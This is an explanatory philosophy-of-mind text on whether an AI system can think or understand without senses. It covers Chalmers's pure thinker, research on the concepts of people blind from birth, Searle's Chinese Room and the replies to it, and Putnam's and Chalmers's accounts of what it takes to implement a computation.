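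No known human being thinks without ever having had a working sense, and Chalmers thinks it very likely that a person born with none would never develop the ability. He therefore starts his argument with an imagined AI system that has no senses but judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, and he holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a particular reason to think otherwise.

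Thinking might turn out to have a hidden nature that involves the senses, much as water turned out to contain hydrogen, although water without hydrogen might have seemed conceivable before anyone knew any chemistry. Chalmers looks for a theory that would show this about thinking and doesn't find one. Psychologists and philosophers such as Lawrence Barsalou and Jesse Prinz hold that all human concepts, even mathematical ones, have a sensory basis. Chalmers replies that the evidence supports this for concepts such as *red* but not for *two*, and that Barsalou himself allows that an AI system might have concepts with no such basis. He gives a similar reply to those who say that thought involves the surroundings, the body or action. He says their arguments make this plausible for some thoughts but leave room for others that don't involve these things.

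The pure thinker would still lack many concepts. Chalmers compares it with a "pure thinker/talker", which also understands and produces language but has no other senses.

| Concepts | Pure thinker | Pure thinker/talker |
|---|---|---|
| *two*, *and*, *exist* | yes | yes |
| *I*, *think*, *judge* | yes | yes |
| *cause*, *law*, *object* | yes | yes |
| *red*, *loud*, *painful* | only in part | only in part |
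| *Barack Obama*, *water* | by description at best | yes, through other people's words |
| *that*, said of a thing in view | no | perhaps, by taking over another speaker's "that" |

With the concepts in the first three rows, a pure thinker could wonder whether something outside it causes its thoughts, or suppose that certain quantities obey a certain law. It would know the world mainly as a structure. Language would give it more, because people often acquire the concept of someone they have never met from conversation or newspapers, and their use of the name goes back to that person. Chalmers concludes that lacking senses limits what a system can think but doesn't prevent it from thinking. He doesn't claim that language models think, since other arguments against that remain.

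When we imagine the pure thinker, we imagine a system that goes through the steps of a proof, and then we add that its states are about numbers. Someone who believes that content requires senses can object that this addition assumes what Chalmers needs to show. Travis made the same kind of complaint when Searle stipulated a hallucination with exactly the features of seeing. Going through the steps correctly is not enough to show that the states are about numbers, since the clerk also applied his rules perfectly and his symbols could have been about the weather.

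This objection weakens the argument from conceivability, but it doesn't show that a pure thinker is impossible. To show that, the critic would have to explain how senses supply the content that rules lack. The explanation is easy to begin for *red* but not for *two*, because Mira can see two shoes and two cars, but seeing them doesn't make her concept apply equally to two proofs or two centuries. The claim that every concept needs sensory backing therefore looks false, or at least unsupported. The critic has a stronger case about thoughts of the outside world, since a description of pure structure might fit many different things.

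Chalmers's pure thinker also has more than symbols. It is conscious and has experiences of thinking and reasoning. Russell would have said that it is acquainted with its own thoughts. So the example counts against the claim that thought requires senses, but it doesn't show that thought is possible without any experience. Chalmers notes that pure thinkers are possible even if all experience is sensory, as long as a being with no experience can think, but he doesn't argue in this paper that such a being can.

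### What people blind from birth know about seeing

People blind from birth offer a partial test. John Locke thought a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow yet suppose that "yellow" referred to their texture. Educators in the 1930s believed that blind people's words for visual things were empty, and called them "verbalisms".

Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, asked 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults to rate how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. The 2,041 pairs included verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", and verbs for giving off light, such as "glow" and "flash". The researchers then compared each group's average ratings with those of 266 other sighted people. For verbs of seeing, the correlation was 0.81 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group, where 1 would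 mean that two sets of ratings put the pairs in the same order. For verbs of light, it was 0.93 for the blind group and 0.91 for the sighted group. Both groups separated long, intense looks from brief ones, and both arranged the verbs of light by brightness and steadiness.

Bedny and colleagues think it unlikely that the blind participants relied only on which words tend to occur together, partly because similarity ratings of this kind predict how people perform on other tasks, such as sorting things into categories. They also cite Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied in the 1980s. Kelli held out her hands when told to look, and hid an object in her pocket when asked to make sure her mother couldn't see it. Her behaviour is better evidence than the ratings, because she had to know that a pocket blocks other people's view of an object, not just how people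 talk about pockets.

Blind and sighted people agree less about how particular things look. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults to sort cards naming 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour.

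If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, colour should have been their best subject. Sighted participants could describe their colour groups in a word or two, while their descriptions of shapes were long and varied. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. When they asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot and 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said that sharks have scales, as fish do, and they were right, although most sighted participants said skin. (A shark's scales are hard to see with the naked eye.)

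Locke explained the difference between shape and colour in another way. Blind people have felt round things, so they can connect the word "round" with experience, but they have no experience of white to connect with the word "white". The researchers admit that their data can't fully rule this out. This matters here because, if Locke was right, touch helped blind people understand the words about shape.

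Colour is therefore the best test of what language alone can teach, since nothing in hearing or touch corresponds to it. Blind people know a good deal about colour. When asked which colours resemble which, some blind adults reproduce the usual colour wheel, though others give quite different answers. Early-blind participants in one such study said they had learned from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and about how to dress to please sighted people, according to The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind people's knowledge of colour includes understanding as well as isolated facts. People born blind understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, according to the National Eye Institute (2021).

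In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Both groups expected more colours on objects that benefit from being colourful, and one blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention. Individual blind participants' answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted comparison group, compared with 0.72 for sighted participants. The researchers also put the questions to a text-only version of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, whose answers had an average correlation of about 0.5 with those of each human group. Its explanation for its answer about manuals referred to most of the manuals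 it had "seen". Because it had never seen one, a sensible answer about colour is not evidence of visual experience, even when it comes with a reason.

Knowledge from language may also take a different form in the brain from knowledge gained through the senses. *Two forms of knowledge representations in the human brain* (Wang et al., 2020) compared brain activity related to the colours of objects in sighted people and in people blind from birth or early childhood. Some regions carried information about colour only in the sighted, while a region at the front of the left temporal lobe carried it in both groups. The paper concluded that sighted people store what they know about colour in two ways, one derived from the senses and the other from language and reasoning, and that blind people have only the second. This fits Chalmers's view that someone without the relevant sense can partly possess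 a concept such as *red*.

*Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* quotes a passage by the twelfth-century Andalusian writer Ibn Tufayl about what a blind person lacks. In it, a blind man gains his sight and walks through a town he knows. The colours match what people had told him and nothing looks wrong, but the visual experience is new to him and brings him great joy.

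### From one missing sense to none

These studies are strong evidence against the claim that each concept needs experience from its own sense. People can learn from language what glancing is and how it differs from staring, without ever having done either. Sight still helps children learn words. *The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, 2024) found that although 40 children blind from birth were on average about half a year behind sighted children in vocabulary, they did learn to talk.

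The results don't show that a system with no senses could learn the same things. Blind people can hear, touch, smell and feel pain, and they move about among the objects that others describe to them. Even their knowledge of verbs of seeing may draw on these experiences. A glance is shorter than a stare, just as a tap is shorter than a grip. "Blaze" and "glow" differ in intensity, as do a shout and a murmur. Someone who has felt and heard such differences may need language only to learn that they also apply to light and looking. Colour is harder to explain this way, but blind people learn which things have which colours, and they have handled many of those things, such as bananas and clothes.

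People might be able to think without any one of the senses and still need at least one. The evidence from GPT-4 comes closer to the case of no senses, but it concerns answers, and whether answers of that quality require content is in dispute. If Chalmers is right that a person with no senses would probably never begin to think, experiments on people can't settle whether thought requires a sense either, because that would be a fact about how human minds develop, and a computer doesn't have to develop from an infant.

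## What does the Chinese Room argument show?

The text-only GPT-4 gave sensible answers about the colours of objects it had never seen. Long before language models existed, people took good answers from computers as a sign of understanding. In the late 1970s some artificial intelligence researchers claimed that their programs understood simple English, and Searle devised the Chinese Room to refute them.

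### Schank's stories and Searle's room

Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. One of these, SAM, relied on "scripts", stored outlines of what usually happens in a situation such as a restaurant meal. If a story described a man who was very pleased with his hamburger and left a large tip, such a program could answer that he ate the hamburger, although the story didn't mention it.

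Searle examined two claims that enthusiasts made about such programs: that the machine literally understands the story, and that its program explains how people understand stories. He called this position strong AI and had no objection to weak AI, which holds only that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He was careful not to attribute strong AI to Schank. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank had written in 1978 that SAM "understands stories" about subjects it has knowledge of, and by 2015 he held that no computer understands what people tell it.

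Searle tests a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory says all minds do. He imagines being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which to him is just squiggles. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first, and a third, with more rules that tell him which characters to hand back. The people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the rules a "program" and the characters he hands back "answers". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

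The people outside also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those too. Both sets of answers look equally good to them, but he understands only the English stories. Searle concluded that a computer running the program doesn't understand the Chinese stories either, because it has nothing that he lacks. Since he never relied on the details of Schank's program, he took the argument to cover every program.

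Searle was more cautious about whether programs explain human understanding. Perhaps he understands English by manipulating more symbols in his head. He admitted that he hadn't ruled this out, and said only that nobody had given any reason to believe it. So the thought experiment was meant to show that running a program isn't enough for understanding, which leaves open whether it is part of what understanding requires.

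Searle had several forerunners. Leibniz, in his *Monadology*, imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk inside it as in a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Turing's chess program of 1948, which a person could carry out without knowing there was a game, has nearly the same structure as the Chinese Room. Anatoly Mickevich published the story "The Game" in 1961 under the name A. Dneprov. In it, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours doing small calculations and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking.

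Searle changed the story by having one person carry out the whole program. Dneprov's students each carry out only part of theirs, and Leibniz's visitor only looks at the machine. So the man in the Chinese Room can tell us whether following the program has taught him any Chinese.

### Two arguments

The Chinese Room is the basis of two arguments that are easy to confuse. The narrow one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is roughly as follows.

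1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for conversing in Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

This argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The story supports the premise that Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese. However, Searle doesn't run it alone, because he needs the rule book, the paper and the stock of characters. If he and these materials run the program together, the fact that he doesn't understand Chinese doesn't show that something can run it without understanding Chinese. The first premise also describes only one form of strong AI. A supporter could instead say that running the program creates something that understands Chinese, and that this needn't be the thing that runs the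 program.

Searle published a more general argument in 1984.

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. So programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

Syntax is constitutive of semantics if having meaning simply consists in having the right syntax. The general argument is valid if "purely formal" means that running a program gives a machine nothing relevant to the mind except syntax, but not if it means only that programmers specify programs by their form, because a machine that runs one might have other relevant properties. Whether it has them is a separate dispute.

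Here the story supports the premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics. A single case of the right syntax without any meaning would establish this premise, but the meaning would have to be missing from the whole room, not just from the man's mind. The three-symbol system, whose rules fitted both rain and even numbers, gives the premise only a little independent support because the system was so small.

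Both arguments therefore need more than the premise that the man understands no Chinese. The narrow argument also requires that he is what runs the program, and the general argument requires that nothing else in the room understands Chinese.

### The man and the system

The most common objection is the systems reply. Its defenders agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say that he is only part of a system, as a processor is part of a computer, and that the whole system does understand it.

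Searle was embarrassed even to answer the systems reply. He thought only someone in the grip of an ideology could believe that a man doesn't understand Chinese but the man together with some bits of paper does. He also complained that the reply begs the question, because its defenders simply insist that the system understands.

The complaint is fair, but Searle's argument has a gap whether or not the system understands. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Copeland points out that Searle's premise is about the man but his conclusion is about the system. Someone might as well argue that because Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, the company that employs him hasn't either. *Block's Reply*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes the philosopher Ned Block making the same point about Bill and a sale of uranium. Copeland claims only that we can't find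 out from the man whether the system understands. He thinks that a system running SAM would not.

We can't find out by asking the system either. It would answer in excellent Chinese that it understood, but we are trying to decide whether to take such answers at face value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT, a language model, answered yes when asked whether it understood English words. When then asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it answered that it lacked genuine comprehension. A system trained on people's writing could produce either answer whether or not it understood anything.

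Searle also argued that the systems reply would make understanding far too common. At some level of description, he said, his stomach processes information and runs any number of programs, yet nobody thinks it understands anything. A defender can answer that the stomach doesn't run a program for conversing in Chinese. Searle's response was that an observer could choose to treat the stomach's input and output as information, but that raises a further dispute about what it takes for a physical system to run a program.

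### Memorising the rules

In his main answer to the systems reply, Searle imagines that the man memorises the rules and all the characters, does every calculation in his head, and works outdoors. The man still understands no Chinese, and Searle says that the system can't understand any either, because everything in the system is now in the man.

This change helps the narrow argument considerably, since nobody can now object that the rule book and paper contribute to the processing. But Copeland finds that the argument depends on an unstated principle: if a person can't do something, no part of that person can do it. Searle gives no reason to believe this, and Copeland offers a counterexample. In it, researchers imprint a program on a small area of a man's brain without affecting his other abilities. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of past and future. The researchers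 type in formulas, and the proofs appear on a screen. The man can't make sense of any of it, so he can't prove the theorems himself, even though part of him can.

Searle could insist that the prisoner can prove theorems, since part of him can. But then the prisoner would be wrong to deny it, and the man who memorised the Chinese program might be wrong to deny that he understands Chinese. Searle could also say that the principle is false for proving theorems but true for understanding. Copeland thinks this is unlikely to work, and points out that Searle was willing to say that his brain understands English. So Searle can't object that a part of a person is the wrong sort of thing to understand a language.

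Unlike the prisoner, who does nothing to produce the proofs, Searle's man deliberately carries out every step. But a person can carry out every step of a process without knowing what it achieves, so the man's deliberate involvement doesn't guarantee that he would notice any understanding it produced. Someone who had memorised Turing's chess program could play a decent game without knowing that chess exists. Understanding may differ from playing chess in this respect, but Searle needs an argument to show that it does.

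### A second understander

Critics who accept that the man understands no Chinese even after he has memorised the program often say that someone else in his head does. The computer scientist John McCarthy gave an early version of this answer in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll. McCarthy agreed that Mr. Hyde understands no Chinese, but held that Dr. Jekyll would if he met certain other conditions for understanding. Block and the philosopher David Cole compare the case to multiple personality, in which two distinct persons share one head.

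Philosophers call a general form of this answer the virtual mind reply. On this view, running the program creates a new mind that understands Chinese, much as running a video game creates characters that aren't identical with the console. The man still doesn't understand Chinese on this view and, contrary to the systems reply, neither does the whole system. The philosopher John Haugeland argued that the man only implements the new mind, so his ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant.

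Cole supports the reply with examples of questions the room might be asked. Schank's programs answered a few questions about restaurants, but Searle wanted his conclusion to cover programs that could talk about anything. The people outside could therefore ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't give Searle's height or describe his breakfast, because his memories, beliefs and tastes play no part in producing them.

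Cole then imagines a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers express one set of memories and opinions, and the Korean answers express quite a different set. The respondent in each language denies knowing any of the other language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole argues that the respondents would be two different minds, because one mind can't both know Korean and not know it. Two different minds can't both be identical with the one man who runs the program, and Cole concludes that neither is.

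Cole's case supports only the conditional claim that if running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, that understanding belongs to someone other than the man. It doesn't show that there are any minds there besides the man's. A novel can contain letters from two characters with incompatible memories, and nobody thinks the book contains two people. But the conditional claim is enough to damage Searle's argument, because the man would report that he understands nothing whether or not this other person existed.

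Searle had anticipated the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, and replied that they are nothing alike. The English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. The Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". This accurately describes what the man knows about the characters, but he and his critics disagree about whether anything else in his head knows more. Still, Searle is right to ask his critics what would connect the Chinese subsystem's symbols with hamburgers. Many of them answer that the system would need senses and a body, and so concede that running a program in a closed room isn't enough.

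### Harnad and Penrose defend Searle

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad edited the journal that published Searle's article, and for years he meant to refute it, but he ended up defending it. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) restates Searle's target as the view that mental states are nothing more than the running of the right programs, no matter what runs them. If so, a person who runs the program has whatever mental states come with it. We can't normally observe whether another mind understands, but if understanding comes from the program alone, Searle can run the program himself and find out. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope".

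Harnad's version answers critics who say that a computer is the right sort of thing to run the program and a man is the wrong sort, because they are admitting that it matters what runs the program. It is less effective against the virtual mind reply. Someone who thinks the program creates a mind that understands can say that it creates the same mind in the computer and in the man's head, so it doesn't matter which of them runs it. On this view, the man doesn't become that mind by carrying out the steps, so the periscope shows us only his own mind.

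Harnad regards the second understander as an ad hoc invention. The man would have to create a second conscious mind in his head, without knowing it, by memorising and manipulating a great many meaningless symbols. Harnad says that people could save even creationism with such speculations. He admits that they show the Chinese Room argument is "not a proof", but he considers its conclusion the only plausible prediction from what we know.

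The charge of being ad hoc seems unfair, because people who believed that the right program produces understanding wherever it runs were already committed to its producing some in the man's head. This consequence is surprising, since nobody, as far as we know, has acquired a second mind by memorising rules. But no one has memorised a program that could hold any conversation a person can, and we can learn little about such a case from people who memorise telephone numbers or multiplication tables.

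Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, finds it very implausible that carrying out a program could produce a disembodied understanding that has no effect on the consciousness of the person carrying it out. He asks us to imagine the people of India sharing the processing. It does seem incredible that their work would produce an additional understander. Cole has a thought experiment that counts against this intuition. Suppose that each of Mira's neurons were conscious and thought only in Chinese. They would presumably find it incredible that they were producing someone who understands English by squirting chemicals at one another, but they would be wrong.

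Searle also used a crowd to answer philosophers who thought his argument didn't apply to neural networks. He imagined a gym full of people who speak only English, doing the work of a network's units and connections. None of them knows any Chinese, and he concluded that the gym as a whole couldn't learn any. Copeland sees the same mistake here as in the original story, since Searle again infers something about the whole from facts about the people in it.

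Copeland finds a second mistake. Even if the gym doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that the network it simulates can't. Searle himself often warned that a simulation can lack the properties of the thing it simulates, as a simulated storm lacks the wetness of a real one.

This second objection helps today's language models less. These networks run as programs on digital computers, so a sufficiently patient person could in principle do the same arithmetic with pencil and paper. He would be running the same program rather than simulating some other kind of device. The objection about parts and wholes still applies to him.

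### Is the argument only an intuition?

Another objection, which Block and Dennett both raised in their 1980 replies to Searle, is that his argument relies on an intuition, a judgement that seems obvious but that nobody has argued for. Dennett called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump". Block said that we should sometimes give up our intuitions about what can think, and that we might need to revise our concept of understanding as we learn more about minds and machines.

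It matters which intuition they mean. Searle thought it quite obvious that he wouldn't understand the Chinese stories, and that intuition is well supported. The philosopher Larry Hauser suggests that the man in the room might understand Chinese without being aware of it. Harnad allows that a person can know a telephone number in something like this way, when her fingers can dial it but she can't recall it. But he says that exchanging letters for a lifetime without knowing what any of them said would be more like sleepwalking, and that we wouldn't call it understanding a language.

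The judgement that nothing *else* understands Chinese is much less certain. When critics pointed out that "understanding" covers many kinds and degrees, Searle answered that the word clearly doesn't apply in some cases, such as his car and his adding machine. That is a good reply to the objection that the word is too vague for the argument to work, but it doesn't show that a system with a native speaker's command of Chinese is another clear case, because such a system, unlike an adding machine, could tell a joke or revise its interpretation of a story.

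Paul and Patricia Churchland designed a parallel case in 1990 to show how an intuition of this sort can mislead us. In their example, a sceptic tests James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves by waving a magnet in a dark room. The theory implies that this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the sceptic concludes that the theory is false. He has produced waves, but he moves the magnet far too slowly for them to be visible. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that Searle similarly slows thinking down until we no longer recognise it.

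Dennett goes further, holding that speed is essential to intelligence because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time will not survive. But as the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues, extreme slowness doesn't prevent a system from thinking. If aliens thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would still understand our own languages. So slowness doesn't explain why the room might lack understanding, though it may help explain why we find it so hard to imagine that the room understands anything.

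Searle could reply to the luminous room with a claim from his 1980 paper, that formal properties have no causal powers of their own except the power to produce the next step when the machine is running. Electromagnetic waves have physical powers, and physics explains how they light up a room when their frequency is high enough. Searle could say that symbols have no comparable powers that would explain how they produce understanding at any speed. This is a real difference between the two cases. But to rely on it, he has to show that only the formal properties of a running program matter, and the story about the man doesn't show that. The luminous room doesn't prove that programs can understand, but it shows that failing to see understanding in the Chinese Room is poor evidence that there is none.

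### How do we know that anyone understands?

Mira knows that her neighbour understands English because of how he speaks and acts. According to the other-minds reply, if a computer behaves just as well, she should say that it understands too. This is close to Turing's 1950 proposal, known as the Turing test, that we should count a computer as intelligent if it can pass for a human being in a typed conversation.

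Searle answered the other minds reply in only a few sentences. He said the question is what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argued that understanding can't be just a program and its output, because those can exist without it. He added that psychologists take it for granted that minds exist and can be known, just as physicists do with physical objects.

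Searle is right that there is a difference between understanding and the evidence for it. A monkey hitting the keys of a Chinese typewriter at random could, by a very unlikely fluke, type sensible answers to an hour of questions without understanding them. So good answers don't guarantee that whatever produced them understands. But this distinction doesn't settle how much weight to give the evidence. If a system can deal with any question we choose, for years on end, its answers need an explanation other than chance.

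Searle gives behaviour more weight as evidence of a mind than his short reply suggests. He says that we credit dogs and monkeys with mental states because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and because they are made of similar stuff to us. He thinks we would credit a humanlike robot with them too, but would stop once we learned that a program accounted for everything it did. This would be reasonable if we already knew that programs can't produce understanding. Someone who doesn't yet accept this will say that the program explains how the robot understands, much as neurons explain how people do.

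### What is left of the argument

Searle refuted the claim that whoever carries out the right program thereby understands what it produces. The man with the memorised rules carries out the program, but he understands no Chinese. So we can't infer from good answers alone that the person or device working them out understands them. If a computer's processor does nothing more than the man does, we have no reason to say the processor understands.

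Searle didn't show that the system as a whole can't understand Chinese, or that running the program can't create a mind that does. The man in the room wouldn't understand Chinese whether or not the system or such a mind did. So the room isn't an established case of perfect Chinese conversation with no understanding anywhere behind it. Searle needs another argument to rule out understanding in the system or in a mind the program creates.

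In a paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt separate two claims that "strong AI" can refer to. The first is that any program that passes the Turing test *must* understand, which they think Searle refuted. The second is that a computer can be programmed to meet our ordinary standards for understanding, which they think his argument doesn't affect. They are right about the second claim but concede a little too much on the first, since its defenders can still say that something in the room understands. But those defenders haven't established that it does, and the lucky monkey example shows that good answers alone can't establish it.

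The general argument of 1984 has a similar problem. To prove that syntax is insufficient for semantics, Searle needed a whole system that has syntax without semantics, but the story shows this only of the man in the room. The premise may still be true, as the three-symbol system suggests. But it applies to computers only if Searle is also right that a running machine has nothing beyond its syntax that could give rise to meaning.

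## Is a running computer doing nothing but syntax?

The first premise of Searle's general argument is that programs are purely formal. This is true of a program on paper, because it is defined only by its symbols and their order. But a printed program can't cause anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Dennett's point that it can't even add two numbers until a machine runs it.

A running computer is a physical object in which millions of transistors change state because other transistors have done so. Unlike the man in the Chinese room, it has no part that recognises symbols by their shape. Engineers call some voltages 1 and others 0 because this helps them design and program the machine, but it would work the same way whatever names they used. So even if programs are purely formal, the computers that run them may not be.

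Chalmers made this point with a parody, which the Stanford Encyclopedia repeats. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is absurd because a cook who implements the recipe uses flour, butter and a hot oven. In computing, implementation is likewise a relation between an abstract program and a physical system that runs it.

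Searle's best answer, from 2010, is that systems can implement the same program whatever they are made of, so we can't learn anything about the biological powers by which brains cause thought from the fact that a system implements a program. A recipe, by contrast, specifies its ingredients. Searle drew a similar contrast in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but it has to produce a certain physical effect, and nobody claims it could be made of pigeons. Yet the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn said that pigeons trained to peck in the right way could carry out a computation.

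This answer greatly weakens the parody, since a cake is crumbly because of ingredients the recipe requires. But machines that run the same program share a pattern of states causing other states, as well as a description. Dennett holds that the right causal pattern is what could give something a mind, and Searle's answer doesn't rule this out. In 1990 Searle tried to show that the program isn't really in the machine.

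### A wall that runs a word processor

Turing defined computation using a device that writes 0s and 1s on a tape. A home computer has no actual 0s or 1s inside it, only things that people can treat as 0s and 1s. Searle concluded that everything is a digital computer under some description. On his view, the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because it contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements matches the program's structure. A big enough wall is then running every program, including any program that the brain runs.

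His other conclusion, which matters more to him, is that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, because physical states count as symbols only relative to someone who interprets them that way. Similarly, explorers might find rocks shaped like chairs, but the rocks don't function as chairs until someone uses or regards them as chairs. If he is right, he conceded too much in the Chinese Room argument by assuming that a computer has syntax of its own. Explaining minds as computation would also be hopeless, because computation would need a mind to interpret it.

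The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had helped to create the computational theory of mind, published a more detailed argument in 1988. Chalmers (1996) sets it out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Putnam describes a machine that only alternates between two states, A and B. He then considers a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity keep changing the rock slightly, so its complete physical state is never the same twice. For each minute, Putnam groups together all the states the rock passes through.

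| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| State of the machine | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

He then defines a physical state *a* as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and a state *b* as being in any of the others. The rock alternates between *a* and *b*, just as the machine alternates between A and B, so Putnam concludes that the rock implements the machine. The same method works for any machine that has a finite number of states and takes no input. If running the right program of this kind were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds.

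### What an implementation has to do

Putnam's grouping covers only what the rock did. Chalmers replies that an implementation must also support counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. If the rock were in state *a*, however it got there, it would have to go into *b*. But if the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock would have been in quite different states, and nothing in Putnam's construction ensures that those states would have belonged to *b*.

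Most programs also specify steps that a given run never reaches. A lift's program determines what happens when someone presses 5, even if nobody does that day, and a physical system implements the program only if it has the corresponding dispositions. If Searle's wall were running WordStar, pressing a different key would have to put a different letter in the document. Block makes the same objection to the wall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Haugeland adds that a system must be able to reliably write symbols and read them back, which a chance pattern among molecules doesn't allow.

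Chalmers finds that this reply isn't enough on its own. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. He proves that the rock then meets the counterfactual requirement for every machine without inputs. He explains that such machines are trivial because each goes through a fixed sequence of states, as a wind-up toy does, and nobody should have thought that a mind was like that.

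Adding inputs allows the track to branch, but a problem remains. Imagine a device that outputs 0 whatever number it receives. A second device checks whether the number is prime, then also outputs 0. If the first device keeps a record of its inputs and has a dial, it counts as implementing the second, even though it never tests the numbers.

Chalmers therefore requires an implementation to have the right parts. In his combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of values, and each value belongs to a separate part of the physical system. Each part's next value depends on the present values of other parts. This prevents Putnam from grouping total states as he likes, because changing one part and leaving the rest alone must also have the right effect. A sham implementation could satisfy the definition only if every part kept a record of every other part. With three parts, it would triple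 in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that his definition should exclude even such a system but doesn't. Still, no wall or rock comes close to satisfying it.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's. It argues that over a limited time, every open system goes through the same trace of states as a machine running a given program. This would still be a problem if having a mind depended only on the steps a system actually takes. Maudlin gives a reason to think that consciousness might depend only on those steps. It is hard to believe that disconnecting an idle part of a machine would change what the machine is experiencing at that moment. For understanding, however, it seems right to also consider the steps a system would have taken in other circumstances. A recording of Mira discussing the rain contains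 all the right words, but it doesn't understand the conversation, because it would carry on unchanged if the other person switched to football.

Searle anticipated some of this, conceding that a stricter definition of computation, which mentioned the causal relations among a program's states, would probably avoid the result that everything is a computer. But he thought a state would still be computational only because someone had given it a computational role. Rey objects that even if physics doesn't define what it is to be a "1", it doesn't follow that being a "1" depends on an observer. That seems right, since physics doesn't define hearts either, and Searle himself says that hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks. Chalmers's pattern of causes doesn't need a user, unlike a chair, which needs one because it is for sitting on.

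Searle also argued that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware. He saw that this was awkward, because people explain a key's effect by saying which text editor the machine was running. He answered that such explanations refer indirectly to the programmer's intentions. But if lightning had assembled an identical machine, without any programmer, pressing the key would have had the same effect. Although the program adds no new force to those of physics, running a different one changes what the machine would do.

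### One gate, two computations

Even if implementation is objective, the causal facts about a machine don't quite settle what it computes. A single logic gate, one of the small circuits engineers use to build computers, is enough to show this. One such gate outputs 7 volts if both its inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise.

| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | If 7 is labelled 1 | If 4 is labelled 1 |
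|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 7 and 4 | 4 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 4 and 7 | 4 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

With the first labelling the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. With the second it computes OR, because the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Both descriptions fit what the gate does and would do, so we can't use counterfactuals to choose between them. But no labelling makes the gate compute "exactly one input is 1", because that function gives each output for two of the four input combinations, whereas the gate gives 7 volts for only one.

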